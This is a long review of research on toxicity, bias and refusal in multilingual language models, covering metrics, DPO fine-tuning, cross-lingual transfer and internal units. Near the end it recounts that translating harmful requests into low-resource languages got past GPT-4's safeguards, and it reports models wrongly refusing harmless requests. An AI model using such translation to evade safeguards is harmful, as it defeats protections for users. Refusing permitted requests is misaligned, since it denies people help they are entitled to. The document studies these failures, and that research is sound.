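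The choice of moderation tool can determine whether a language has a working filter. On RabakBench, Tan and colleagues measured an F1 of 64.0 for OpenAI's tool in Singlish but only 7.4 in Tamil, while Llama Guard 4 scored 60.6 in Singlish and 73.0 in Tamil. Researchers at the Annenberg School for Communication compared seven moderation systems, including Perspective and OpenAI's tool, and found that they often disagreed on the same hate speech. A team that switches tools may therefore see its chatbot's measured toxicity rate rise or fall even if the chatbot hasn't changed.

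### How researchers count toxic text

Most multilingual studies give a model the beginning of a text and let it write several continuations, because one continuation might be harmless by luck. Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, had models write 25 continuations per prompt, each 20 tokens long, and scored them with Perspective. They then reported two measures that have become standard. If sᵢⱼ is the score of continuation j for prompt i, and there are N prompts, these are

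$$\text{expected maximum toxicity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{j}\, s_{ij}$$

$$\text{toxicity probability} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\!\left[\max_{j}\, s_{ij} \geq 0.5\right]$$

The symbol **1** stands for 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. Suppose a model writes three continuations for each of two prompts. The continuations score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 for the first prompt and 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 for the second. The maxima are 0.7 and 0.3, so the expected maximum toxicity is 0.5. One of the two prompts led to at least one toxic continuation, so the toxicity probability is 50%, although only one continuation in six was toxic.

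With 25 continuations, the difference can be much larger. For mGPT, a multilingual model with 1.3 billion parameters, the toxicity probability averaged 46.8% over 17 languages. It fell to 3.9% after preference tuning in English. If every continuation had the same chance p of being toxic, independently of the others, the toxicity probability P would be

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^{25}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = 1 - (1-P)^{1/25}$$

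The untuned model's toxicity probability of 46.8% then corresponds to a p of about 2.5%, or about one toxic text in 40. The tuned model's 3.9% corresponds to a p of about 0.16%, or about one in 630.

The assumption fails for real prompts because some are much more provocative than others. If 47 prompts out of 100 lead to toxic text half the time and the other 53 never do, the toxicity probability is again about 47%, since 25 continuations of a provocative prompt almost always include a toxic one. But 23.5% of all continuations are toxic, more than nine times the 2.5% from the formula.

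Differences between prompts can only push the true rate above the formula's figure, so 2.5% is a minimum for the untuned model. The maximum is about 24%, because if more continuations than that had scored at least 0.5, those alone would have raised the average score over all continuations above 0.121. After tuning, the true rate lies between 0.16% and 3.9%. The average score fell from 0.121 to 0.028, which is a better guide to the change in typical text than the drop from 46.8% to 3.9%.

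These figures don't measure how often ordinary users meet abuse, because the prompts were written or chosen to provoke it. A 20-token limit can also allow different amounts of text in different languages. *Apertus* compared four tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, and found that all of them need more tokens for some languages than for others. When a tokenizer splits a language into smaller pieces, 20 tokens hold fewer words and leave less room for an insult.

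Models may also continue a text in the wrong language, so Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2024), in *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Debiasing and Detoxification in Multilingual LLMs*, scored only continuations in the language of the prompt. They measured language consistency separately by having each model continue harmless sentences in 19 languages other than English. Gemma 2 9B wrote 83% of its continuations wholly in the right language, while Llama 3 wrote 15%. A toxicity score for Llama 3 in Czech would therefore cover only the small part of its output that was in Czech.

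### Multilingual collections of prompts

Both teams took their prompts from RTP-LX, which has around 1,000 per language. Some are professional translations from RealToxicityPrompts, and others were written by hand to provoke culture-specific abuse. The researchers used only the 17 languages that Perspective could score, which include Czech, Hindi and Indonesian but not Hausa, Persian or Tamil. Reports in such studies that toxicity fell "across languages" therefore apply only to languages that already had a classifier.

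PolygloToxicityPrompts also covers 17 languages, but its 425,000 prompts come from text that people wrote for other reasons. This makes them a better test of how a model handles ordinary web text, including long passages. Lemofouet and colleagues describe another collection, LinguaSafe, which covers 12 languages, including Malay and Bengali. It includes translated prompts, prompts rewritten for the local culture, and prompts originally written in each language, so researchers could check whether a model that does well on translations also does well on native prompts.

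Li and colleagues report that RTP-LX and PolygloToxicityPrompts both found more toxicity in languages with fewer resources. The true difference is larger than the measured one if classifiers miss more insults in those languages, as Perspective did with the Hindi word, and smaller if they raise more false alarms. Finding out which is the case requires human labels in each language.

### Harms that translated tests miss

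A translated test contains the questions that its original writers considered important. Lemofouet and colleagues summarise a 2025 study by Inuwa-Dutse of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B in Hausa, a major West African language. The model described toxic local products as safe for people and wrote culturally inappropriate text that could amplify hate speech.

A translated English test would not have included a question about those products, because people in English-speaking countries don't use them. A toxicity classifier would not have flagged the advice, since it contains no insult. The model also did not comply with a harmful request, because asking whether a product is safe is not harmful. The study gives examples rather than a rate, so it shows that such failures occur but not how often.

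The advocacy group ADL wrote the test in *Lost in Translation*, published in July 2026, partly with Persian speakers in mind. Researchers put eight questions about antisemitism and that year's war with Iran to GPT-5, Gemini 3 Fast, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.1, asking each question ten times in English and ten times in Persian. All four models rejected antisemitic ideas less clearly in Persian.

One question was whether recent American behaviour towards Iran had been "Jewlike". In English, Gemini called the word antisemitic. In Persian, it mostly discussed national interests and military strategy and rarely mentioned antisemitism. Persian has a common adjective with this meaning, which people use as an insult without comment. ADL suggests that the word is common in the Persian text models are trained on, but that objections to it are rare. Objections are similarly rare in forum threads.

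Other gaps had less to do with culture, and better labels for Persian insults would not fix them. ChatGPT gave nearly 300 links in its English answers and none in its Persian ones. Gemini's English answers named the war and mentioned American casualties, while its Persian answers discussed American involvement as a future possibility.

These findings are an advocacy group's interpretation of the answers, with no score or error rate. ADL reports 800 responses, but the method it describes would produce 640. The researchers read the Persian answers as translated by another Gemini model, and a native speaker checked only 20 responses. Translation could have softened some wording, just as it can hide an insult from an English classifier. But it could not have removed 300 links, and the contrast over "Jewlike" is too large to come from wording alone.

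### Why bias tests disagree

Social bias is even harder to compare across languages, because different tests often rank the same models differently. Two of the three tests Neplenbroek and colleagues used, CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, compare paired sentences such as "women are bad drivers" and "men are bad drivers", much as Barikeri and colleagues did with DialoGPT. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model assigns a higher probability to the stereotyped sentence, so the ideal score is 50.

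MBBQ uses multiple-choice questions instead. For example, a text might mention an old man and a young man outside a computer shop, followed by a question about which of them is bad with technology. The right answer is that there is not enough information, and a model that keeps picking the old man gets a higher bias score. The ideal score is 0. The table gives averages over the languages other than English in each test. The MBBQ scores are for questions where the text does not contain the answer.

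| | CrowS-Pairs (ideal 50) | StereoSet (ideal 50) | MBBQ (ideal 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aya 23 | 57.9 | 51.9 | 0.133 |
| Aya Expanse | 59.5 | 53.2 | 0.059 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 57.1 | 52.5 | 0.025 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 62.2 | 53.2 | 0.018 |
| Llama 3 | 58.8 | 57.4 | 0.053 |
| Llama 3.1 | 59.3 | 57.4 | 0.085 |
| Mistral 0.3 | 57.0 | 53.1 | 0.067 |

Gemma 2 9B and Aya 23 rank so differently across bias benchmarks that a developer could make either model look good by choosing the test. Gemma 2 9B is the most biased model on CrowS-Pairs but the least biased on MBBQ, while Aya 23 is the most biased on MBBQ but the least biased on StereoSet.

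The tests give different results partly because they measure different behaviour. A model may assign a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence and still answer "not enough information" when asked directly, especially if its developers trained it to answer questions carefully. The tests also cover different prejudices. StereoSet includes race, religion and profession, which MBBQ omits, but lacks MBBQ's categories for age and disability.

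The non-English averages also cover different languages. Those for CrowS-Pairs include Arabic, Chinese and Maltese, those for StereoSet include Korean and Turkish, and those for MBBQ cover only Dutch, Spanish and Turkish. On CrowS-Pairs, a single model's score typically varied by five or six points between languages, about as much as the gap between the best and worst models. Some StereoSet sentences are machine-translated and may contain translation errors. CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet also target stereotypes common in the United States, so a Korean score mostly measures whether the model has learned American stereotypes in Korean.

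A model that understood no Maltese would have no consistent preference between the two sentences in a pair, so it would score close to the ideal of 50. A bias score in a low-resource language therefore means little without a test of how well the model understands the language.

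## Whether English fine-tuning reduces toxicity and bias in other languages

Developers who lack labels and a good toxicity classifier for Hindi can still fine-tune a model in English and hope that it improves in Hindi too. Researchers use the term cross-lingual transfer when training in one language changes a model's behaviour in another. Two experiments with the same English training pairs found that preference tuning makes models less toxic in other languages, but their results differ on which languages gain most and on some of the side effects. The evidence on social bias is more limited and harder to interpret.

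### The DPO objective

Both experiments used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. Each training example has a prompt x, a preferred continuation y⁺ and a rejected continuation y⁻. Training lowers the average of this loss over all examples:

$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^- \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

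Here π is the probability that the model in training gives to a whole continuation, and π₀ is the probability from a frozen copy of the original model. The first fraction is the factor by which training has changed the probability of the preferred continuation, and the second is the same factor for the rejected one. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. With a larger β, a smaller change in the probabilities is enough to lower the loss, so the model stays closer to the original. Both teams set β to 0.1.

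Before the first update, both fractions are 1 and their logarithms are 0. Since σ(0) is 0.5, the loss is 0.693. Suppose a few updates double the probability of a polite continuation and cut that of the toxic one to a quarter. The expression inside σ becomes

$$0.1 \times \left(\log 2 - \log \tfrac{1}{4}\right) = 0.1 \times (0.693 + 1.386) \approx 0.208$$

σ is now 0.552 and the loss 0.595. Further updates push in the same direction, but more gently as the gap widens. To bring σ to 0.9, the first fraction has to be about 3.5 billion times the second. That sounds extreme, but the probability of a continuation is a product over all its tokens. If both continuations are 20 tokens long, a relative shift by a factor of three per token is enough.

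The loss depends only on the ratio of the two fractions. It would also be 0.595 if the polite continuation had become half as probable and the toxic one a sixteenth as probable. The probability lost by both would then go to other text, which could be clumsy or in the wrong language, because the formula has no term that penalizes either. DPO can therefore make a model less fluent as well as less abusive.

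### English training, tested in 17 languages

Li, Yong and Bach trained six models on 24,576 pairs of machine-written English continuations, with one continuation in each pair preferred and the other rejected. The prompts came from Wikipedia. One prompt describes how a song did in the charts, and its rejected continuation includes a swear word. The training text contained no conversation and no language other than English.

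The models then continued provocative RTP-LX prompts in 17 languages, including English. In the table, toxicity probability is again the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation out of 25. Perplexity comes from a separate multilingual model, and higher values mean less natural text.

| | Toxicity probability before (%) | Toxicity probability after (%) | Average toxicity before | Average toxicity after | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
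|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT (1.3 billion parameters) | 46.8 | 3.9 | 0.121 | 0.028 | 18.7 | 23.7 |
| BLOOM (1.7 billion) | 45.6 | 6.3 | 0.122 | 0.033 | 18.6 | 25.4 |
| BLOOM (7.1 billion) | 49.2 | 14.5 | 0.139 | 0.054 | 19.1 | 21.6 |
| Llama 2 (7 billion) | 55.5 | 21.4 | 0.142 | 0.061 | 14.3 | 17.0 |
| Llama 3 (8 billion) | 64.2 | 20.1 | 0.184 | 0.063 | 16.3 | 19.9 |
| Aya 23 (8 billion) | 56.8 | 23.2 | 0.150 | 0.062 | 15.8 | 18.3 |

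Even Llama 2 and Llama 3, whose pretraining text was mostly English, became much less toxic across the 17 languages. But Llama 3 still produced at least one toxic continuation for one in five provocative prompts. Among the languages tested with mGPT, toxicity fell least in Hindi, Korean and Czech.

The two smallest models improved most, probably because of how they were trained rather than their size. Li and colleagues updated every parameter in those two, but trained the larger ones with QLoRA, which updates only a small add-on with less than 2% as many parameters as the model. The smaller BLOOM also stayed more toxic when they trained it with QLoRA than when they updated every parameter.

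Perplexity rose in every model, a sign of less fluent text. Some of the increase may be an artefact of the prompts, because about 40% of them contain toxic words, and the most natural way to continue an abusive sentence is often with more abuse. The loss of fluency also depended on the learning rate. A higher rate, which makes each update larger, made mGPT less toxic but its text less natural.

The larger BLOOM seemed to keep its other abilities. Its scores on three standard tests in Vietnamese, Russian, Hindi and Chinese all changed by less than a percentage point. But on one of these tests it had scored only 27–29% before the training, close to the 25% expected from guessing, so that test could not have shown much loss of ability.

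A low toxicity score also does not mean the model has learned to respond well to abuse. One Spanish prompt was a threat to kill gay people. Before fine-tuning, mGPT continued it with an insult. Afterwards, it closed the quotation and continued in the style of a news report about the deaths of young people. That may be an acceptable way to continue a document, but a chatbot that receives this message should respond to the threat.

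### How one unit can affect many languages

Li and colleagues explain the transfer by looking at the units inside mGPT, which other researchers often call neurons. As the model processes text, it represents each token as a list of numbers, x. Every layer contains thousands of units, and each unit compares x with its own stored pattern, k. If the two match, the unit becomes active and adds its output, v, to the model's internal numbers. For one layer, the total is

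$$\sum_j a_j v_j, \qquad a_j = f(k_j \cdot x)$$

The activation aⱼ is large when x matches the pattern of unit j and close to zero when x clearly does not. A unit's output makes some words more likely to come next, and researchers can list those words.

To find the units that contribute to toxic text, the researchers trained a simple classifier on mGPT's internal numbers, using English comments. It was right 94% of the time, but labelling every comment harmless would have been right about 90% of the time. The classifier gave them a direction for toxicity, and from the model's 196,608 units they picked the 100 whose outputs pointed most nearly in that direction. They then kept the 36 that were active on provocative English prompts.

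Many of the 36 units promote related words in several languages. One promotes "sex" along with its Spanish, Russian and Indonesian equivalents. Another promotes "corrupt", "insult" and "propaganda", plus parts of similar words in Russian and German. The researchers could not name a theme for at least a dozen of the units.

The team then changed the activations directly to check that these units cause toxic text. Turning down all 36 reduced average toxicity across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032. Turning up just four units related to sex made the text more toxic. The model had completed the English prompt "I want to" with "be a doctor", but now completed it with something obscene, and the same happened in Chinese, French and Spanish.

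English DPO had a similar effect to turning the units down. Before training, toxic prompts activated the 36 units in many languages. Afterwards, the units were less active in all 17 languages. Andrew Lee and colleagues had already found in 2024 that DPO in English leaves a model able to produce toxic text but trains it to avoid activating the units responsible. If Spanish insults depend on the same units as English ones, training a model to avoid those units in English also makes Spanish insults less likely.

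This is good evidence for mGPT, the only model in which the team examined the units. One of the 36 units promotes words for "woman", "girl" and "feminine" in several languages, and others promote "lesbian" and "gay". Training that makes these units less active could also make the model less likely to mention these groups in harmless text, much as the English word lists removed harmless pages about them. Toxicity scores would not reveal this possible side effect, and Li and colleagues did not test for it.

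The same account explains why transfer differs between languages. A unit becomes active only when the model's representation of a sentence matches the unit's pattern. If the model represents a Hindi insult quite differently from its English translation, a change learned in English will have less effect on the Hindi insult.

Li and colleagues measured how similar these representations are using 200 toxic prompts translated into every language. For each non-English prompt, they checked whether the English prompt with the most similar representation was its translation. Toxicity tended to fall by a larger percentage in languages where this was true more often. The correlation was 0.73 for mGPT and between 0.59 and 0.78 for three other models, where 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

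### Supervised fine-tuning and DPO compared

Neplenbroek and colleagues tested whether supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on harmless text would work as well. They assessed seven models in 20 languages and fine-tuned four of them, excluding the other three because they too often continued a text in the wrong language. All four had already been instruction-tuned, meaning trained to follow users' requests. The researchers also fine-tuned the base versions of Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1, from before instruction tuning.

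They used about 95,000 harmless comments from news websites for SFT, and nearly the same English pairs as Li and colleagues for DPO. They also ran SFT on only the preferred continuations from those pairs, which makes the comparison fairer because both methods then imitate the same good examples. The table shows expected maximum toxicity in languages other than English. This is the toxicity score of each prompt's most toxic continuation, averaged over all prompts.

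| | Before | SFT on harmless comments | SFT on preferred continuations | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya 23 | 0.541 | 0.570 | 0.576 | 0.318 |
| Aya Expanse | 0.472 | 0.535 | 0.534 | 0.284 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.495 | 0.559 | 0.571 | 0.442 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.539 | 0.571 | 0.566 | 0.341 |

SFT made all four models more toxic, while DPO made them less toxic. Both methods used the same preferred continuations, so the rejected ones must account for much of the difference.

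An analysis of individual continuations suggests one reason toxicity rose. In their least toxic continuations, the original models often treated an abusive prompt as part of a quotation or headline. They still did this after DPO. After SFT on the news comments, they more often repeated the abuse or continued the sentence without slurs but with the same hostility. SFT may have weakened a helpful tendency from earlier training. BlenderBot had no such tendency, which may be why polite fine-tuning made it less toxic in ordinary English chat.

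Both teams tested Aya 23 and got similar results with DPO. Li and colleagues measured a fall in expected maximum toxicity from 0.559 to 0.303, compared with a fall from 0.541 to 0.318 here. Aya Expanse, a later model that had already received multilingual safety training, started with a lower score and still improved by 40%, so English DPO can further reduce toxicity in other languages even after such training. Gemma 2 improved by only about 11%, or less if its starting score was 0.481, the figure the researchers give elsewhere.

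A much smaller experiment also casts doubt on English SFT. In *Breaking mBad!*, Beniwal, Kim and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four models on 300 polite versions of toxic comments, using one language at a time. They then asked the models to complete toxic sentences that were not in the training data. The table shows average toxicity across the languages tested, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | Before | After English training | After Spanish training | After Chinese training |
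|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya Expanse | 23.3 | 26.2 | 12.7 | 33.4 |
| Aya 23 | 23.0 | 23.3 | 11.8 | 33.0 |
| mT5-large | 26.3 | 10.1 | 10.4 | 9.4 |
| BLOOM (7.1 billion) | 19.9 | 20.3 | 11.9 | 14.7 |

English fine-tuning helped only mT5-large. That model improved by about the same amount whatever the fine-tuning language, so the improvement looks more like a general effect of fine-tuning than transfer from English. In the other three models, English fine-tuning also raised toxicity on harmless prompts. Aya Expanse's score on these prompts doubled from 10.5 to 21.0.

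In Beniwal and colleagues' detailed results, English training made toxicity worse by 1.97 points. They nevertheless list English among the languages that worked well, citing an improvement of 2.34 points, which the detailed results give for Arabic. They attribute the differences between training languages to similar scripts and to each language's share of the pretraining text. Neither factor explains why Spanish worked so much better than English, which uses the same script and usually has a larger share. With so few training sentences, the choice of sentences may matter as much as the language.

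### Less fluent text and the wrong language

A model can avoid abuse in German by switching to English. In an example from Neplenbroek and colleagues, Llama 3.1 continued a German prompt with abuse before English detoxification and with harmless text in another language afterwards. A user who wrote in German would consider the change of language a failure, even if the toxicity score improved.

DPO reduced toxicity most in the two Aya models and Llama 3.1, but on harmless prompts it made both Aya models less fluent and Llama 3.1 less likely to stay in the language of the prompt. It degraded Gemma 2 less, but also reduced its toxicity much less.

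Switching languages cannot explain most of the fall in toxicity. The Aya models became less toxic without any drop in language consistency. Including continuations in the wrong language raised Llama 3.1's toxicity score after DPO only from 0.341 to 0.367, still far below its score before training.

SFT reduced language consistency more than DPO did. Whether trained on the news comments or the preferred continuations, the SFT models also produced less varied text and were worse at answering questions. When prompted in languages other than English, they used more English phrases than the DPO models. However, the continuations that stayed in the right language became more fluent.

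Fine-tuning did not cause the same drop in language consistency in English, so a developer who tests only in English could miss the problem. Part of the damage also appears early in training. Llama 3.1 changed most in the first 20–30% of SFT, so stopping a little sooner would not necessarily prevent it. DPO changed the model more gradually.

### Where the two studies disagree

Li and colleagues found that DPO often made text less varied, whereas Neplenbroek and colleagues found that it made text more varied. Their results were opposite even for Aya 23. Li and colleagues measured the share of distinct words in a continuation, which fell from 0.509 to 0.428. Neplenbroek and colleagues counted only distinct words that were not in the prompt.

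An invented example shows how both results could be right. Suppose a model continues a prompt with ten different words, five of them copied from the prompt. Li's measure gives 1.0, and Neplenbroek's gives 0.5. After DPO, the model writes ten words, two of which are repetitions and none of which are copied from the prompt. Both measures now give 0.8, so variety has fallen by Li's measure and risen by Neplenbroek's.

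The tests differed in other ways too. Li's team used toxic prompts and trained the larger models for up to 20 passes through the data, while Neplenbroek's team used harmless prompts and a single pass. These differences make the contradiction weak evidence about DPO itself. Developers would need to decide whether they care more about repetition within a reply or about copying from the user.

The disagreement over what predicts transfer matters more, because developers want to know in advance whether English training will help in a given language. Li's team found that transfer is linked to how similarly a model represents a language and English. Neplenbroek's team compared how well this similarity and other possible predictors, including each language's share of Common Crawl, correlated with the change in toxicity after DPO.

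| | Correlation with similarity to English | Correlation with share of Common Crawl |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, base | −0.67 | −0.60 |
| Gemma 2 9B, instruction-tuned | −0.22 | −0.30 |
| Llama 3.1, base | 0.08 | −0.44 |
| Llama 3.1, instruction-tuned | −0.20 | −0.40 |
| Aya 23 | −0.28 | −0.12 |
| Aya Expanse | 0.47 | 0.04 |

A fall in toxicity counts as a negative change, so the minus signs in the last column mean that toxicity tended to fall further in languages with more web text. A correlation of −1 would mean that ranking the languages by web text and by improvement gave the same order, and 0 would mean no relationship. Neplenbroek and colleagues say the correlations lie between −0.6 and −0.4 for every model except the two Aya models, but the detailed figure for the instruction-tuned Gemma is only −0.30.

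Greater similarity to English clearly predicted larger falls only for Gemma. For Aya Expanse, it was associated with smaller falls. No measure of how closely a language is related to English, such as language family or grammar, gave a significant result.

The correlation with web text is moderate at best. The researchers report it as statistically significant, but if each of the 16 languages counts once, a correlation of at least 0.4 in either direction would occur by chance about one time in eight. The direction was the same for both versions of Gemma and Llama, which makes the correlation more credible, though the two versions of each model are closely related.

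The Aya models are the most informative exception. Their developers deliberately trained them on 23 languages, including all 16 in this test except Swedish, so Common Crawl is a poor guide to how much Czech or Korean text the models were trained on. Adding enough training text in a language may weaken the link between that language's share of the web and how much it benefits from English fine-tuning. A language's share of Aya's own instruction data did not predict its improvement either.

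The two teams' predictors are also hard to separate. A model that has seen more text in a language usually represents it better, and often more like English. Li and colleagues note that the four languages with the smallest gains in mGPT (Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech) also had the least pretraining text. The teams also measured the fall in toxicity differently. Li's team correlated similarity with the percentage fall, while Neplenbroek's team used the absolute fall, which can be larger in languages where a model was more toxic to begin with. The results are compatible with the explanation that more text improves a model's representations, which in turn improve transfer, but neither team varied the amount of text to test this.

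### Social bias

SFT failed to reduce toxicity but worked better against social bias, because the training text targeted the problem directly. Neplenbroek and colleagues used Panda, a set of about 95,000 English sentences that annotators had rewritten to change a person's gender, race or age, such as changing "women like shopping" to "men like shopping". Fine-tuning on these sentences lowered bias scores outside English on all three tests in nearly every case. Barikeri and colleagues had used a similar swap to reduce religious bias in DialoGPT.

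DPO on a set of pairs written to reduce bias produced a clear improvement only in the Aya models. This set had just 1,100 prompts, so the comparison does not show that SFT is the better method. Toxicity fell steadily during DPO training on a much larger set of pairs, and the researchers suggest that a larger bias set might have reduced bias more.

The benefit varied by type of bias as well as by language. In Llama 3.1, SFT reduced gender bias on StereoSet in all six languages tested. It reduced racial bias in English, Korean and Turkish, and somewhat in Spanish, but not in French or German. Religious bias, which the training sentences did not address, fell only in English and Spanish.

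On the multiple-choice test MBBQ, bias fell more in Dutch and Turkish than in English. The training may not have worked better in those languages, because all four models started with lower bias scores in English and had less room to improve there.

Lower scores on CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet may also partly reflect poorer understanding of the sentences, since the same training sharply reduced the models' ability to answer questions and stay in the right language. MBBQ is less exposed to this problem because its scores include only questions that a model could answer when ordinary first names replaced the social groups. Bias also fell on MBBQ, so loss of ability is unlikely to explain the whole improvement.

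Kumar (2026), in *Lost in Translation: Why Lower Bias Scores Don't Mean Fairer Models*, scored ten models on English bias tests and on translations into seven languages. The average bias score was lower than in English for all 70 combinations of model and language, but scores on individual items were just as far from neutral. The models still had preferences in the other languages, but these followed a different pattern and partly cancelled out in the average.

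Kumar also compared the scores item by item. An item's English score correlated at 0.48 with its score after rewording in English, but at only 0.23 with its score after translation. He did not fine-tune the models, but a debiasing experiment that reports only averages cannot rule out that training changed which prejudices a model shows instead of weakening them.

Stereotypes may also depend less on units shared across languages than swear words do. Gamboa, Feng and Lee (2026), in *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, studied three newer models: Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 and Olmo 3. For each of four languages, they found the 500 units that contributed most to stereotyped answers. Any two languages shared between 6.6% and 30.6% of these units. English and Chinese overlapped most, while pairs that included Filipino overlapped little.

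Even a 6.6% overlap is far more than chance would produce, since two random sets of 500 units in models of this size would share fewer than one on average. The figures are also hard to compare with the toxicity results, because Li's team started with units that were active in English and looked for their effects in other languages, while Gamboa's team searched each language separately. The Filipino sentences used to find the units covered only gender and sexuality, so part of the low overlap may come from comparing different prejudices.

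Silencing bias units lowered Llama 3.1's bias score from 0.47 to 0.07, but its accuracy on general questions fell from 53% to 43%. The side effects were milder in Gemma 3 and Olmo 3, but bias also fell less. Gamboa and colleagues did not test how English fine-tuning affects these units.

There is some direct evidence that a specific skill can transfer between languages. *Open-DeBias* (2025) trained small add-ons for XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual model, on English questions from the test that MBBQ is based on. The model's accuracy then rose on 17 of 18 groups of Korean questions and stayed the same on the other, without any training on Korean questions. On Korean questions about age where the text did not contain the answer, accuracy rose from 47% to 96%.

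XLM-RoBERTa is not a chatbot, and the Korean questions had the same format as the English training questions. The model may mainly have learned to recognise when the text supports an answer. This skill is useful, but it does not mean the model would avoid stereotypes when telling a story in Korean.

Stereotypes without an English counterpart are a harder test. *SESGO* (2025) compared six finished models on matched English and Spanish questions whose text did not contain the answer. Three were more biased in Spanish. Five had higher bias scores on the full set of Spanish questions, which included local stereotypes and expressions. These comparisons do not isolate the effect of fine-tuning, but they show that developers' safeguards leave gaps even in a language with plenty of text.

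### Newer models and languages without a classifier

The models in the two main experiments date from 2022 to 2024. In June 2026, *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* still cited these two studies for its conclusion that preference tuning works better in some languages than in others. The survey calls cross-lingual transfer of safety training unreliable, but it is not independent confirmation because it reports no new experiments and all three of its authors had worked on *Breaking mBad!*.

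There is even less evidence on social bias. *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) cites a 2025 survey that found few attempts to reduce bias in several languages, compared with the number of studies that measure it. Current assistants usually go through much longer preference tuning than any model in these experiments, often in several languages. A developer therefore cannot tell from the figures for Llama 3 or Aya 23 how much an extra round of English training would help a current model.

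The two toxicity studies also leave out the languages where developers most need help, because both teams tested only languages that Perspective could score. Even Hindi, Korean and Czech, where mGPT improved least, have far more text online than Khmer or Tagalog. If transfer weakens as the amount of text falls, it should be even weaker in Khmer and Tagalog, but neither study could check this. Neplenbroek and colleagues did test bias in two smaller languages, Maltese and Catalan, and found less transfer there than in larger languages.

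Perspective's uneven accuracy could also change the ranking of the 17 languages. For example, if Perspective misses Hindi slurs that the model still uses, transfer to Hindi will look stronger than it is.

Local slurs may be especially hard to reduce with English training. *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026) describes a model that learned to handle hate speech from English examples alone. What it learned generally carried over to other languages, but it did poorly on slurs. A unit can promote "corrupt" in several languages because those languages have words with the same meaning. An ethnic slur that only Hindi speakers use has no such equivalent in the English training pairs, and Li and colleagues did not measure whether insults of this kind became less common.

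## Why harmful requests are refused less often in some languages

Fine-tuning in English can make Spanish text less toxic by making certain words less likely. Refusal takes more than that, because a chatbot has to distinguish a harmful request from a harmless one on the same subject, then give a different kind of reply.

A chatbot can fail to refuse a harmful request for two reasons. Its internal representations of harmful and harmless requests may be too similar to distinguish them, or they may differ clearly without leading to a refusal. The user gets the same answer in both cases, but fixing the first problem requires improving the model's grasp of the language, while the second may need only a small adjustment.

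Researchers have known about the problem since 2023, when translating harmful English requests into low-resource languages raised the failure rate of GPT-4's safeguards from under 1% to 79%, as *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) recounts.

### Refusals in 23 languages

In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) tested three small open models in 23 languages. They classed a language as high-resource if it made up more than 1% of Common Crawl, medium-resource if it made up between 0.1% and 1%, and low-resource if it made up less than 0.1%. The six low-resource languages were Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba. Each model received 572 harmful and 500 harmless requests per language, and GPT-4o mini judged whether each reply was a refusal.

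| | Harmful requests refused, high-resource (%) | Harmful requests refused, low-resource (%) | Harmless requests refused, low-resource (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion parameters) | 85.6 | 28.8 | 13.5 |
| Gemma 2 (9 billion) | 94.5 | 70.3 | 10.1 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 83.5 | 32.5 | 5.9 |
| Average | 87.9 | 43.9 | 9.8 |

The models still refused 78.9% of harmful requests in the seven medium-resource languages, which include Arabic, Hindi and Korean. Most of the drop in refusals therefore occurs in languages that make up less than 0.1% of the web. Scarce text does not fully explain the drop, because Gemma refused 86.2% of harmful requests in Swahili, one of these languages. That is about the same share as Qwen and Llama refused in high-resource languages.

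A high refusal rate can also be misleading, because a model that understands a language poorly may refuse harmless requests too. Aziz and colleagues therefore subtract the percentage of harmless requests refused from the percentage of harmful requests refused. In Yoruba, Qwen refused 249 of the 572 harmful requests (43.5%) and 199 of the 500 harmless ones (39.8%), a difference of 3.7 points, so its refusals had very little to do with whether the request was harmful. In Amharic, its difference was −1.0 points, meaning it refused harmless requests slightly more often than harmful ones. In Swahili, Llama refused fewer harmful requests (38.6%) than Qwen did in Yoruba, but it refused hardly any harmless ones (0.8%), a difference of 37.8 points.

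Measuring only how often a model refuses harmful requests can also hide wrongly refused safe questions from ordinary users. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) tested the same Llama and Qwen models in English and 11 other languages. One model refused harmful requests about equally often in every language, but it refused safe questions that merely look dangerous more often in the other languages (13.0% to 23.7%) than in English (6.4%).

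GPT-4o mini identified refusals reasonably well, and people agreed with it on 92.5% of the 600 replies they checked. When it was wrong, it more often counted an answer as a refusal than the reverse, so the true refusal rates are probably a little lower than those in the table.

### Harmful requests with low scores

To find out which of the two failures was responsible, Aziz and colleagues looked inside the models. They averaged each model's internal numbers for harmful requests in the ten high-resource languages, did the same for harmless requests, and took the direction from the harmless average to the harmful one. Any new request x then gets a harmfulness score:

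$$s(x) = h(x) \cdot v$$

Here h(x) is the list of internal numbers at the last token of the request, and v is the direction, scaled to length one. The score is higher when the request looks more like the harmful examples.

The scores still separated harmful from harmless requests in the low-resource languages. The AUC was above 0.85 in most languages, and in all of them it was far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. It was high even in several cases where the model rarely refused.

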